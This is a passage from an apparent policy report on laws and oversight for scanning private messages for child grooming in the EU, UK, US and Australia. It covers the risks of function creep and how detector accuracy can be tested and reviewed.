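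That definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of grooming, because it refers to an offence in a 2011 directive. The offender must be an adult who proposes a meeting for sexual purposes and takes steps towards it, or who asks the child for sexual pictures. The child must be below the age of sexual consent, which ranges from 14 to 17 in the EU. If an adult asks a 16-year-old for nude pictures, that could count as solicitation in Ireland, where the age is 17, but may not in Germany, where it is 14.

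The law does not mention extortion. A blackmailer who demands more pictures from a child below the age of consent commits solicitation, and any sexual picture of someone under 18 counts as abuse material. But a demand for money from a 17-year-old boy is not in itself solicitation or abuse material. Neither are threats between teenagers, since solicitation requires an adult offender, or threats to adults. The exception therefore does not seem to protect a company that scans text for these threats.

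Companies that scan for grooming must first assess the effect on privacy and consult a data protection authority. Those that were already scanning when the law took effect have eight months to finish both steps, if they start within one month. A person must confirm every suspected case before the company reports it, but this rule does not apply to known images. Companies must delete the data within 12 months. They must also publish yearly figures that include false positives, which they did poorly under the old law.

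Two of the conditions could affect which detectors a company can use. First, the software must look for grooming through objective risk factors, such as an age gap between the people in the chat or signs that one of them is a child. A detector that judges only the wording of a chat, like the sliding-window method, would probably not meet this condition on its own. Second, software that scans text must be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" and able only to detect patterns. That describes older classifiers fairly well, but a large language model seems to deduce the substance when it names the victim, the type of abuse and the passage that supports its conclusion. A company could reply that a model that outputs only a score is still just detecting patterns. The law does not define "substance", so whether such a model is allowed may depend on guidelines that the Commission must request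 from the European Data Protection Board.

A company that removes a user's content or blocks their account must tell them how to complain, but it doesn't have to tell a user that it has reported them if it hasn't blocked them. The preamble gives that user a right to go to court, though the right is of little use if they don't know about the report.

The exception does not apply to audio, or to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". This wording seems to exclude client-side scanning, both on the sender's phone before the app encrypts a message ("will be") and on the recipient's phone after the app decrypts it ("has been").

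### The talks on permanent rules

The Council, Parliament and Commission have been negotiating permanent rules since December 2025, in three-way meetings called trilogues. In 2022 the Commission proposed that authorities could order services, including encrypted ones, to scan their users' messages. Neither Parliament nor the Council accepted this, and they want almost opposite things instead:

| Question | Council | Parliament |
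|---|---|---|
| Can a company choose to scan private chats? | Yes, permanently | No |
| Can authorities order it to scan them? | No | Yes, if a judge approves |
| Whose chats? | Any user's | Those of specific suspects |
| What can it look for? | Known images, new images and grooming, though some governments want less | Known images only |

Parliament wants to require scanning, but only of suspects' messages, while the Council would let companies choose to scan everyone's. Parliament would also limit scanning to known material. This matters most for grooming, because no database of known grooming chats exists, so the limit would end all legal scanning of text in private messages.

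The Commission shares the Council's preference for broad voluntary scanning. Within the Council, at least nine governments want it to cover new images and grooming as well as known images, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. France and Hungary call grooming a red line. Meister reported that Italy, Poland and Austria were sceptical in June of any scanning by companies. Germany seems divided. Its government rejected scanning without grounds for suspicion in 2025, but a campaign alliance says the interior ministry now supports it if it is voluntary.

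Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told netzpolitik.org that any text permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. According to minutes published by Meister, the Council's lawyers also rejected the proposal for voluntary scanning because it still involved general searches of private communications, but they saw no problem with scanning public content.

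Governments doubt that Parliament's alternative would work. Police can already get a suspect's data from a provider, so a scanning order against that suspect might add little. The main reason to scan text is to find adults nobody suspects yet, and most victims in Thorn's survey had not reported the offender to a platform. This is a good argument for wider scanning, but the software would then have to examine many innocent people's chats, with the false alarms that result when grooming is rare.

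A compromise might limit scanning to the riskiest chats. Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), a Swedish campaigner's summary of the Council's note on the September trilogue, reports that some governments might accept search plans, later reviews and limits to parts of a service or, where possible, to individual users. One such limit could be to scan only an adult's first messages to an unfamiliar child, which would raise the base rate. But the Council presidency insisted that the rules must not prevent or delay voluntary scanning, and it had no mandate to accept Parliament's proposed orders against specific suspects. The trilogue ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026).

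#### The Irish draft

The negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to exclude encrypted content from the law. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency until the end of 2026, has since reopened the question. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), a draft that the French news site Contexte published on 1 December would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning.

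Removing the clause would not oblige any company to scan encrypted chats. The 2021 exception protected encryption only in its preamble, and the large encrypted messaging services did not start scanning messages on phones while that exception applied. But the clause would matter if a company changed its policy or a government pressed it to do so. The lawyers therefore have a reasonable point, even if removing the clause would have no immediate effect.

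The latest proposals might combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, called this "ridiculous". In his view, lawmakers can't settle a dispute between mass surveillance and targeted measures by adopting both.

#### The scientists' letter

By 1 December, 594 scientists and security researchers had signed an open letter against the scanning proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Castro (2026), in *Chat Control*, put the number at over 600 a day later. The signatories argue that software cannot reliably detect abuse images or grooming, that an error rate of a few percent would expose millions of people's private information, and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent users. They compare scanning to putting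 a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes, and support Parliament's demand that authorities examine only the messages of suspects identified by a judicial authority.

The signatories' argument about error rates is strong for text, where false flags can far outnumber true ones. It is weaker for known images, because Google's reviewers confirmed nearly all of the company's hash matches. The signatories still consider image matching much less precise and secure than its promoters first claimed, and the false matches that researchers created for Apple's system partly support this view.

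In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework* (2026), child protection groups ask for permanent rules that let companies voluntarily detect abuse in private messages.

The Council's ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December. The negotiators scheduled the next trilogue for 8 December and hoped to finish then, but Reuter thought this far from certain. The Irish presidency had also considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and talking to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, although it denied having contacted them. If the talks fail, the temporary exception still applies until April 2028.

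### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including grooming. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that show companies how to comply, but the Act forbids it from using them to recommend software that analyses private messages. The codes therefore tackle grooming in other ways, such as default settings that stop strangers from messaging children.

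Ofcom can also send a particular service a notice under section 121 of the Act, ordering it to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse content in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom must first obtain an expert's report and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate. The technology must meet minimum accuracy standards approved by the government.

A useful standard for text would set a minimum recall and a minimum precision at a realistic base rate, because overall accuracy means little when grooming is rare.

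Section 121 does not exempt encrypted services, and Signal and WhatsApp threatened to leave the UK over it. In September 2023 a government minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible. His statement reassured some critics, but it left the power in the Act, and Ofcom could later take a different view of what is feasible.

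Ofcom does not seem to have issued any such notice. Its newest child safety rules leave out client-side scanning, as Martin reported, and Ofcom has no power to regulate devices. The plan for phones to detect nude images would therefore need either a new law or the cooperation of Apple and Google.

### The United States

US law requires companies to report online enticement they know about, but not to look for it. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, a large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Companies must also preserve the contents of a report for a year, which is the maximum the EU allows.

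Requiring companies to search private messages could make it harder to convict offenders. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government, so police usually need a warrant to read someone's messages, but the amendment does not restrict private companies acting on their own initiative. If Congress ordered companies to scan every chat, a court could treat them as government agents searching without a warrant, and might exclude the evidence they found.

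Government encouragement can be enough to turn a private search into a government one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that federal rules allowed but did not require private railways to carry out, because the government had encouraged the tests. Critics of the EARN IT Act, a bill first introduced in 2020 that would have made it easier to sue platforms over child sexual abuse material, warned that it could likewise turn platforms' scanning into a government search.

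Courts have also ruled on what police and NCMEC may open without a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC was part of the government or acting as its agent when it opened an email that AOL's software had flagged. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to view images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had looked at. Other appeals courts have allowed such viewing, partly because a hash match makes it almost certain what the file contains.

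That reasoning would not work for grooming, because a text classifier's score comes nowhere close to certainty about what a chat contains. A report is therefore legally safer if a moderator has read the chat before the company sends the report. In the United States, this review protects the prosecution's evidence as well as innocent users.

### Australia

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets industry groups draft codes for different kinds of service. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can write binding standards instead if a code is too weak. It rejected the drafts for messaging and file storage services in 2023, and its own standards took effect in December 2024.

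Some messaging services must now detect known child abuse material where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. They do not have to build a weakness into their encryption or develop a new way to decrypt messages, but a service that cannot scan must take other suitable steps.

Australia limits compulsory detection to known material, as the European Parliament does, so nobody has to scan text for grooming. However, it does not share Parliament's rule that only suspects can be scanned. The regulator can also require companies to report on how they deal with grooming and sexual extortion. These reports may show outsiders how companies use text detectors, but companies do not have to adopt one.

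### The human rights tests

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments to require online services to carry out general monitoring of what users send or store. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, distinguished general from specific monitoring in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about public posts. It allowed a court to order the removal of content identical or equivalent to a post already found illegal, as long as the platform did not have to assess the content independently. Matching known images fits the Court's idea of specific monitoring fairly well, but grooming detection does not, because it requires a new judgment about each conversation.

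The ban on general monitoring duties does not cover voluntary scanning, because companies choose to do it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private communications and personal data, still applies. The preamble to the 2026 exception acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users. Lawmakers must therefore show that this interference is necessary and proportionate, and must leave the core of those rights intact. Stefan von Raumer, the president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily.

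The Court's rulings on state surveillance are strict. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the core of the right to privacy. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only when a country faces a serious threat to its national security, for a limited time and under independent review. Fighting serious crime does not justify such analysis. Since that case concerned data about messages, the Court would probably be at least as strict about software that examines the messages themselves.

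Supporters of scanning can answer that these cases concerned states, not companies, and that authorities see only chats a moderator has confirmed. Governments also have a duty to protect children. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Finland because its law gave police no way to identify the person who posted a sexual advertisement about a 12-year-old boy. Even in *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU Court of Justice accepted the general retention of IP addresses to fight serious crime, and noted that this may be the only way to identify people who share child abuse images.

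These are good reasons to let police identify a suspect, but weaker reasons to examine everyone's conversations to find one. The case for voluntary scanning is strongest where the software rarely makes mistakes and examines few people, and scanning all text for grooming does badly on both counts. The Court has not ruled on voluntary scanning by companies, so Gregorová's prediction that it would fail is plausible but untested.

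The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate and violated the right to private life. Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to provide the means to decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, complained that the order would affect other users too, and the Court agreed that Telegram could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone.

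The judgment would be a serious obstacle if Britain or an EU country ordered a service to weaken its encryption. Its effect on client-side scanning is less certain. A government could argue that the Court's reasoning does not apply because scanning on the phone leaves the encryption intact. Opponents could reply, as Abelson and colleagues argue, that software which checks every message for the authorities defeats the purpose of encryption just as thoroughly. The Court was mainly concerned that a measure aimed at a few suspects would expose everyone else, and this would also apply to compulsory scanning on all phones. It would not apply in the same way to a warning that stays on a child's own phone, because no message or result would reach the company or the state.

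## Could scanning for grooming be extended to other speech?

The EU's exception lets companies search private messages only for child sexual abuse. Many critics worry more about later uses, because software that already checks everyone's chats could be set to look for other things. They call this scope creep or function creep, and it can take four forms. The software may look for new content, such as drug deals or political speech. A service may scan new users, such as adults who never write to children. Flagged messages may go to new recipients, such as other police agencies. Or lawmakers may make a temporary power permanent.

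### Changing what a detector looks for

Software that works from examples is easy to redirect. The published code of Roblox's Sentinel works the same way whatever its harmful and ordinary examples are about. In the documentation, Roblox suggests the method for "any rare text classification problem" in which examples are scarce. If a platform replaced its grooming examples with messages by union organisers, the same code would flag people who write like union organisers. Nobody has published a test of how accurately it would do this. The switch would probably not need many examples, since Roblox's system ran on about 13,000 harmful snippets in 2025.

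A language model that works from a written policy is even easier to redirect to other kinds of speech, while a detector like the sliding-window model would need thousands of newly labelled chats.

An outsider could not see any of these changes. The app would look the same, and reading Sentinel's public code would not reveal them, because each platform supplies its own examples. Platforms keep these private for a good reason, as they include excerpts from abused children's conversations. Roblox also updates its examples continually as analysts review cases, so a change of purpose could look like routine maintenance. The company says publicly that it wants to apply the technique to images and video to find "potential safety risks", a broader term than child endangerment.

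Image matching can be redirected too. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) tested whether a government could use a scanner for abuse images to watch a place, by secretly adding hashes chosen to match photos that people take there. Altering about 5% of the hash database produced surveillance rates of more than 40%. The researchers also found that a scanner designed to resist this attack would probably be worse at finding illegal images. The experiment does not show that any government has tried this.

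Supporters of scanning acknowledge this risk in principle. Levy and Robinson give the example of a regulator with duties beyond child safety that covertly uses the image-scanning list to find terrorism images. They propose publishing a fingerprint of the list, which could reveal such a change, but there is no equivalent for text.

### New content: the Cleanfeed precedent

The clearest precedent is website blocking. In 2004 BT, a British internet provider, launched Cleanfeed, a system for blocking sites that the Internet Watch Foundation had identified as containing child abuse images. Film studios later asked the High Court to make BT use the same measures against Newzbin2, a members-only site that helped people find pirated films, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2011). The judge agreed, and Out-Law's *High Court forces BT to block links to pirate site* reported that this was the first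 order of its kind under UK copyright law. The final order of 26 October 2011, which SCL's *Newzbin Block* reproduces, named Cleanfeed and gave BT 14 days to comply.

It therefore took seven years for a tool built to fight child abuse to be used against film piracy. Its existence probably helped the studios, because BT could hardly argue that it was unable to block a website when it was already blocking others.

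But Cleanfeed differs from the case critics fear. It blocks access to websites and does not read messages. A court also extended it in a public, reasoned judgment under existing copyright law, and BT could argue against the extension. A secret change to a detector's examples would have none of these protections.

### PhotoDNA's record

The main evidence against the slippery-slope argument is PhotoDNA, which companies have used since 2009. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who developed it with Microsoft, told Fairbrother (2021) in an interview in *Digital Crime Scenes* that critics had predicted disaster ten years earlier and had been wrong. He added that nobody objects to spam filters, even though they could equally be used to stop people from sending links to the New York Times.

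This defence is only partly right. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a government used the shared lists of abuse images to find political speech, but the technique has spread well beyond child abuse, partly through Farid's own efforts. In June 2016 he and a campaign group offered companies a free tool called eGLYPH for finding extremist images, video and audio, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Hany Farid ‘changed the world’ by combating child porn*. He said in Dartmouth's *Farid to Facebook (and Others)* (2017) that the technology for identifying child abuse images could also identify extremist content.

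The Counter Extremism Project noted that companies did not take up eGLYPH at first, but in December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google announced plans to match terrorist images and videos in a similar way. Their shared database began with material related to Islamic State and expanded to a wider range of violent extremism after a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. Facebook said in 2018 that it used PhotoDNA to remove al-Qaeda videos. Other services use image matching to find intimate pictures shared without the subject's consent.

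Many people would welcome all of these uses, and Farid seems to be one of them. He told Fairbrother that companies had resisted scanning for abuse images because it "opens the gate" to dealing with terrorism, illegal drugs and misinformation, which he thought they should deal with. So he denies that scanning leads to the censorship of dissent, but does not really deny that one use leads to another.

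If there were a 16% chance each year that some government would turn the abuse lists against political speech, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting from 2009 to 2026 without it happening. The 17 years without such misuse therefore only make yearly risks above 16% unlikely. Smaller risks also add up, and a yearly risk of 5% comes to 64% over 20 years. The record is much better evidence if each of the many companies using PhotoDNA, in many countries, is a separate opportunity for misuse. It is weaker evidence if misuse would have stayed secret.

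The comparison with spam filters is weaker than it looks, because a spam filter moves a message to a folder where the recipient can still find it and does not report the sender to the police. Users would probably notice missing messages if someone misused a spam filter, but if someone misused a grooming detector, a stranger would read the chat and the people in it might never find out.

PhotoDNA's record is also a poor guide to text detection. PhotoDNA looks for images that people have already judged to be abuse, so its scope widens only if someone adds other kinds of images to the list. A text detector generalises from its examples and flags conversations that nobody has reviewed. Farid drew much the same contrast in an essay for 5Rights, a children's charity, citing a Facebook classifier that was wrong about one time in ten when distinguishing broccoli from marijuana. Classifiers have improved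 since, but they still generalise from examples instead of matching items to a list.

### New users

There is less evidence that scanning spreads from one group of people to another, and most of it is proposals. The Irish draft would remove the clause that explicitly protects encrypted chats from voluntary scanning, so the messages of people who use encrypted services could eventually be scanned too. Cleanfeed did not expand to more people, because the court order applied only to customers whose connections already ran through the system.

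One argument in the EU negotiations does push towards scanning everyone. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* reports that the Council insists scanning should find at least as many abuse items as voluntary scanning does now. Scanning fewer people would probably fail this test. For instance, scanning only an adult's first messages to an unfamiliar child would raise far fewer false alarms but also catch fewer groomers. If a law made the current total a minimum, scanning would be much easier to widen than to narrow.

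### New recipients

Europol, the EU's police agency, has asked for more than the European Commission's proposed scanning law was meant to give it. At a meeting with the Commission in July 2022, weeks after the law was proposed, Europol requested unfiltered access to the data that scanning would produce and wanted the technology applied to other crimes too. *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini, 2023) reported these requests from the meeting's minutes. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* quotes the minutes as recording Europol's view that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement".

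The minutes show that Europol made the request, but not that it succeeded. More than four years later, negotiators are still discussing a law that would cover only child sexual abuse. Europol told Computer Weekly that its operational use of personal data is subject to tight supervision.

Europol's earlier conduct suggests that the request was serious. When police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, Europol was mainly supposed to pass data between national forces. According to Computer Weekly, it also kept copies and set out to train seven machine learning models on them. Outside supervision worked in this case, as Europol paused the project after the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, opened a formal review.

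Europol has since begun regularly receiving companies' reports. Its EU Cares system, in use since October 2023, automatically downloads child abuse material from NCMEC, checks it against Europol's own records and sends it to national police. Europol warned in its assessment of the system that incorrect data could wrongly identify someone as owning or distributing such material. Under its revised rules, Europol can also receive personal data in these cases directly from companies, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties group. These changes did not alter the purpose of the reporting, but they gave more people's data to an agency that has asked to use it more widely.

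Messages can also reach the police without scanning. In April 2022 police in Nebraska received a tip about a buried fetus and charged a mother and her 17-year-old daughter over the burial. Fortune (2022) reported that in June a detective sought a warrant for their Facebook messages to find out whether the baby had been stillborn. The messages discussed buying abortion pills, and prosecutors then charged the mother with helping with an illegal abortion. Meta said the warrant had not mentioned abortion.

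ABA Journal's *Mom is charged with aiding daughter's illegal abortion* reports that the investigation in this case began before the June 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, and that Nebraska's 20-week ban dated from 2010, although people often connect the case with the ruling. No detector was involved. The case shows that police can obtain messages a company can read, for reasons the sender never considered. End-to-end encryption would have prevented Meta from handing over the text, although police could still have searched the phones.

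Detectors add to this risk because flagging a chat can create a copy of messages that would otherwise have disappeared. Investigators may also look beyond the original suspicion, as San Francisco police did with the father Google had reported.

### A temporary power made permanent

The best-documented form of creep is the extension of temporary scanning rules, because its supporters propose it openly. The EU has already prolonged its temporary exception and revived it after it lapsed, and both the Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, as Reuter reported.

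Supporters do not regard this as creep. ECLAG and DOT Europe (2026), representing child rights groups and the technology industry, argued that companies had voluntarily used well-established detection tools for more than a decade. On this view, the temporary law preserved an older practice until lawmakers could agree on permanent rules. That is a fair account of matching known images, but it is less convincing for text, where detectors are newer and few companies have reported using them.

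The agencies that receive reports also have an interest in continuing to receive them. When Parliament's vote on 26 March 2026 confirmed that the exception would expire, the head of Europol publicly expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Europol may well have been right that investigations would suffer, but once police depend on a source of information, they will oppose giving it up, whether or not the original case for it was strong.

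### How strong is the slippery-slope argument?

A slippery-slope argument is only as good as its weakest step. The case that scanning for grooming will lead to scanning for political speech has several steps, and the evidence for them varies:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone could redirect a detector cheaply | Established, by Sentinel's documentation and the hash database experiment |
| Police or private interests will ask for wider use | Established, by Europol in 2022 and the film studios in 2011 |
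| Some of these requests will succeed | Established for website blocking, but not for grooming detectors |
| An extension will reach lawful political speech | A prediction |
| People will not notice it or will be unable to reverse it | Partly established, because outsiders cannot see a detector's examples |

Nearly 500 researchers warned that on-device scanning could later be used to look for political messages, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The risk is serious, but they were describing what the technology could do. Whether it is used that way depends on the government, the courts and the press in each country. A company that operates worldwide might resist a government demand in Germany to scan for political messages but give in to the same demand in a country with no independent courts.

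Plans for scanning can also become narrower. In 2022 the Commission wanted compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. A compromise draft from the Council of the EU (2025) would have excluded text and audio, and the governments later dropped compulsory scanning. Public opposition has so far narrowed the planned law, although the Irish draft shows that this can change.

Demand for wider scanning may also be limited. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2023) found that companies can detect most other kinds of abuse effectively without scanning content, and that child abuse material is the main exception. This weakens the case for extending scanning to other crimes, but police may still be tempted to use a scanner that is already running because it would be convenient.

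Opponents of client-side scanning have objections that would apply even if it were never extended to other uses. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) treats that extension, known as function creep, as a separate objection. Without it, attackers could still exploit the software, and the authorities could in effect learn from the absence of an alert that a phone contained nothing illegal.

### Which safeguards would block which kind of creep?

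The safeguards that people propose most often work against different forms of creep:

| Form of creep | Purpose limit in law | Public change log | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | Blocks it unless lawmakers amend the law | Exposes it, if the log covers the examples | Lets lawmakers reconsider |
| New users | Blocks it only if the law limits whom a service may scan | Exposes it, if the log covers whose chats are scanned | Lets lawmakers reconsider |
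| New recipients | Blocks it only if the law limits who may receive the data | Exposes it only if the log also covers disclosures | Lets lawmakers reconsider |
| Temporary power made permanent | Has no effect | Has no effect | Forces a new vote |

A purpose limit is the strongest of these safeguards against scanning for new kinds of content. A company that searched private messages in the EU for signs of a protest could not rely on the exception, which covers only child sexual abuse. Such a limit would not have helped in Nebraska, where police had a warrant. A law could go further and forbid police to use a flagged chat to investigate unrelated offences. The limit would also need enforcement, since several large companies kept scanning when the exception lapsed, and no authority seems to have stopped them.

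A company cannot publish excerpts from children's chats in a change log. It could publish the date of each change and the number of examples added in each category, but readers would have to trust that it had categorised them correctly. Simple counts would be more useful for tracking who receives the data. A negotiating text from the Council of the EU suggests that the planned EU Centre on child sexual abuse should count how many of Europol's requests for access it grants and refuses. A sudden rise would at least prompt questions. Outsiders now have to request documents, and Europol released only part of its correspondence about the scanning law, according to the European Ombudsman (2025).

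An expiry date gives a law's opponents a chance to bargain. Parliament used the April 2026 expiry to demand limits, and the replacement law explicitly excludes encrypted messages. But renewal can become routine if lawmakers receive no better evidence each time.

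## What oversight do these systems need?

Lawmakers deciding whether to renew a scanning law need to know how often the software is wrong and what happens to the people it flags. Collecting that evidence requires checks before a detector starts, while it runs and after a moderator has read a chat. EU law already requires many of these checks, but so far companies have done them poorly or have not shown that they did them.

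### Before a company starts scanning

A company should first write down what the detector is for, in enough detail that an outsider could later tell if its purpose had changed. "Child safety" is too vague. The statement should name the harm, the users, the data and the people who receive the flags. For example, the purpose could be to find adults who solicit children in unencrypted chats between strangers, so that a moderator can decide whether to report them. The statement should also include what happens after a flag, since the right threshold depends on it.

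The company should then show that milder measures would not be enough. Default settings that stop strangers from messaging children, easier reporting and on-device warnings intrude less than scanning everyone's text. To test this fairly, the company would introduce them first and see how much grooming remains. The result would be rough, since without scanning the company would have to rely on complaints and police requests. Ofcom must consider less intrusive measures before it orders a British service to scan. A company in the EU that scans voluntarily makes this judgement itself, although a data protection authority can advise against its plans.

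That advice depends on a data protection impact assessment, in which a company explains what it will do with people's data, why it needs to, what could go wrong for them and how it will reduce the risk. The EU's 2026 exception requires companies to complete this assessment and, if they use grooming detectors, to report back on how they followed the authority's written advice. Companies that were already scanning have until about the end of March 2027 to finish, so it is too early to tell how strict the authorities will be. The exception does not require companies to publish the assessments. Even a short public summary that included the company's expected error rates would let outsiders compare them with the actual results a year later.

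### Who should run the accuracy test?

Britain has gone furthest towards setting an accuracy standard. In September 2026 the government, on Ofcom's advice, published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse). A technology must meet these standards before Ofcom can order a service to use it.

Under Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), the developer answers questions about its own testing and an assessor grades the answers. Robust evidence earns 5 points, evidence with notable limitations earns 1, and missing or misleading evidence earns 0. The technology needs at least 80% of the available points on performance measures and at least 40% on each of the other objectives, such as avoiding bias. It also needs 60% overall and on each of the four groups of objectives.

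This scoring is more lenient than it looks. If the performance objective had five questions, a developer could give robust answers to four and a misleading answer to the fifth and still score 80%. The developer must measure the false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum. A grooming detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats might therefore pass if its developer documented that rate thoroughly and argued that it suited the intended service. None of the objectives mentions language.

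Ofcom considered independent testing, in which it or a contractor would run every product on the same data, but did not recommend it. Britain's National Crime Agency argued that shared test data could help build trust in the results. Ofcom replied in its *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to consultation* (2026) that even if it prescribed the data, there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run the tests honestly. That is a reason to have someone other than the developers run the tests.

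Independent testing would make the accreditation scheme more expensive. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimates that the whole scheme would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million in its first year with independent testing and £233,000 to £1.8 million without it. Yearly costs after that would be £340,000 to £1.1 million with independent testing and £146,000 to £628,000 without it. The difference seems small for a scheme that could affect everyone who uses a large messaging service.

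Finding test data is probably the harder problem. Few organisations are legally allowed to hold illegal material, according to the study. In its 2024 consultation, Ofcom also looked for ways to avoid test data that developers had already used, since a detector can score well on chats that were used to develop it. Chehbouni and colleagues know of only two distinct public collections of grooming chats, and both take their grooming examples from the same decoy website. Those chats have been online for years, so the training data of language models trained on web text may include them too.

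The test data must also match the detector's purpose. One organisation told Ofcom that a classifier built to detect sexual extortion might label an adult's request for a child's pictures as harmless. That label would be correct in a test of extortion detection, but a service that relied on the classifier to find grooming would miss the case.

Ofcom can still test a product on a particular service before ordering that service to use it. This would be the best time to measure errors on realistic chats, but the rules let Ofcom decide whether a test is needed.

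### How many chats does a test need?

In the earlier example, where 1 chat in 10,000 is grooming, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 86,000 to match the precision that Yubo reports. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that needs enough harmless chats that a worse detector would almost certainly make a mistake. If *n* is the number of chats and the detector makes no mistakes, the condition is:

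(1 − 1/86,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

By this calculation, the detector would have to process about 258,000 harmless chats without a single false alarm. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, 299 chats would be enough.

A test that allows no false alarms will also fail some very good detectors by bad luck. Allowing one or two makes the test fairer but requires more chats:

| False alarms allowed | Harmless chats needed | Chance of passing for a detector with a true rate of 1 in 860,000 |
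|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 408,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 541,000 | 97% |

These numbers apply to one language. Testing each of the EU's 24 official languages separately would take at least 6.2 million chats, so a smaller service would probably have to combine results for its less common languages. The chats should also come from many different people, because 260,000 chats from 1,000 users would repeat the same jokes and relationships.

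If the chats come from real traffic, the tester only has to read the flagged ones, because an unflagged chat cannot be a false alarm. If 1 in 10,000 chats involves grooming, a sample of 260,000 would contain about 26 grooming chats. A detector with a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 1 in 86,000 would flag about 20 of them and about three harmless chats, so the tester would read about 23 conversations. A much worse detector would soon exceed the allowed number of false alarms, and the tester could stop.

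Measuring recall is harder because it requires chats that are known to be grooming. An and colleagues' test set has 69 of them, so an estimate of 78% recall could be wrong by about ten percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to three points would take about 730 grooming chats. One of the two public collections has 497 complete conversations, and developers need some of those for training.

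### While the detector is running

#### Human review

The EU exception requires a person to confirm a suspected grooming case before the company reports it, but it does not specify how. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is looser, because a service that Ofcom has ordered to scan may comply by using the technology without human moderators.

One reviewer is probably not enough for a police report. In the earlier example, single reviewers identified 70 groomers correctly and 100 innocent people wrongly. Two reviewers who had to agree without seeing each other's decisions would confirm about 63 groomers and, if their mistakes were unrelated, only one innocent person. In practice, some ambiguous chats would mislead both reviewers, so the number of innocent people confirmed would be somewhere between 1 and 100. Failing to report seven groomers is a real drawback, but the company could still block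 those accounts or warn the child based on one reviewer's decision.

Companies should also test their reviewers by adding chats with known correct labels to the review queue. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers wrongly confirm fewer than 1 harmless chat in 1,000, a company would need them to judge about 3,000 harmless test chats without a mistake. Google and Yubo have told the European Commission that they train their reviewers and check the quality of their decisions, but the Commission's report gives no results from those checks.

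Reviewers need context to judge a chat, but reading more of it invades more privacy. A sensible compromise would be to show them only the flagged passage at first, with the names removed, and require them to record a reason before opening more. An auditor could then look for reviewers who open far more than their colleagues.

Reviewing can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that viewing disturbing content had damaged their mental health. Shorter shifts, counselling and the right to pass on a case would help reviewers and probably improve accuracy, since tired reviewers make more mistakes.

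#### Looking for missed cases

Reviewers would have to read an enormous number of private conversations to find missed grooming in a random sample of unflagged chats. They can find it much faster by sampling mainly from chats that scored just below the threshold for flagging.

Suppose the detector in the example misses 22 grooming chats out of a million, and 15 of them are among the 10,000 unflagged chats with the highest scores. Reviewers who read 2,000 of these 10,000 would find about three grooming chats, so they could estimate that the group contains about 15. If they instead read 2,000 chats picked at random from all the unflagged ones, they would have about a 4% chance of finding any.

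The detector caught 78 grooming chats, so the company could estimate its recall at no more than about 78 out of 93, or 84%. The true figure is 78%, because the sample left out seven missed chats with low scores. Companies now publish no estimate at all, so even an upper limit would be much more informative. But reading 2,000 chats that are almost all harmless is a serious intrusion, so a company might do it once a year, with a data protection authority's approval, and act on any abuse it finds.

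#### Errors by language and group

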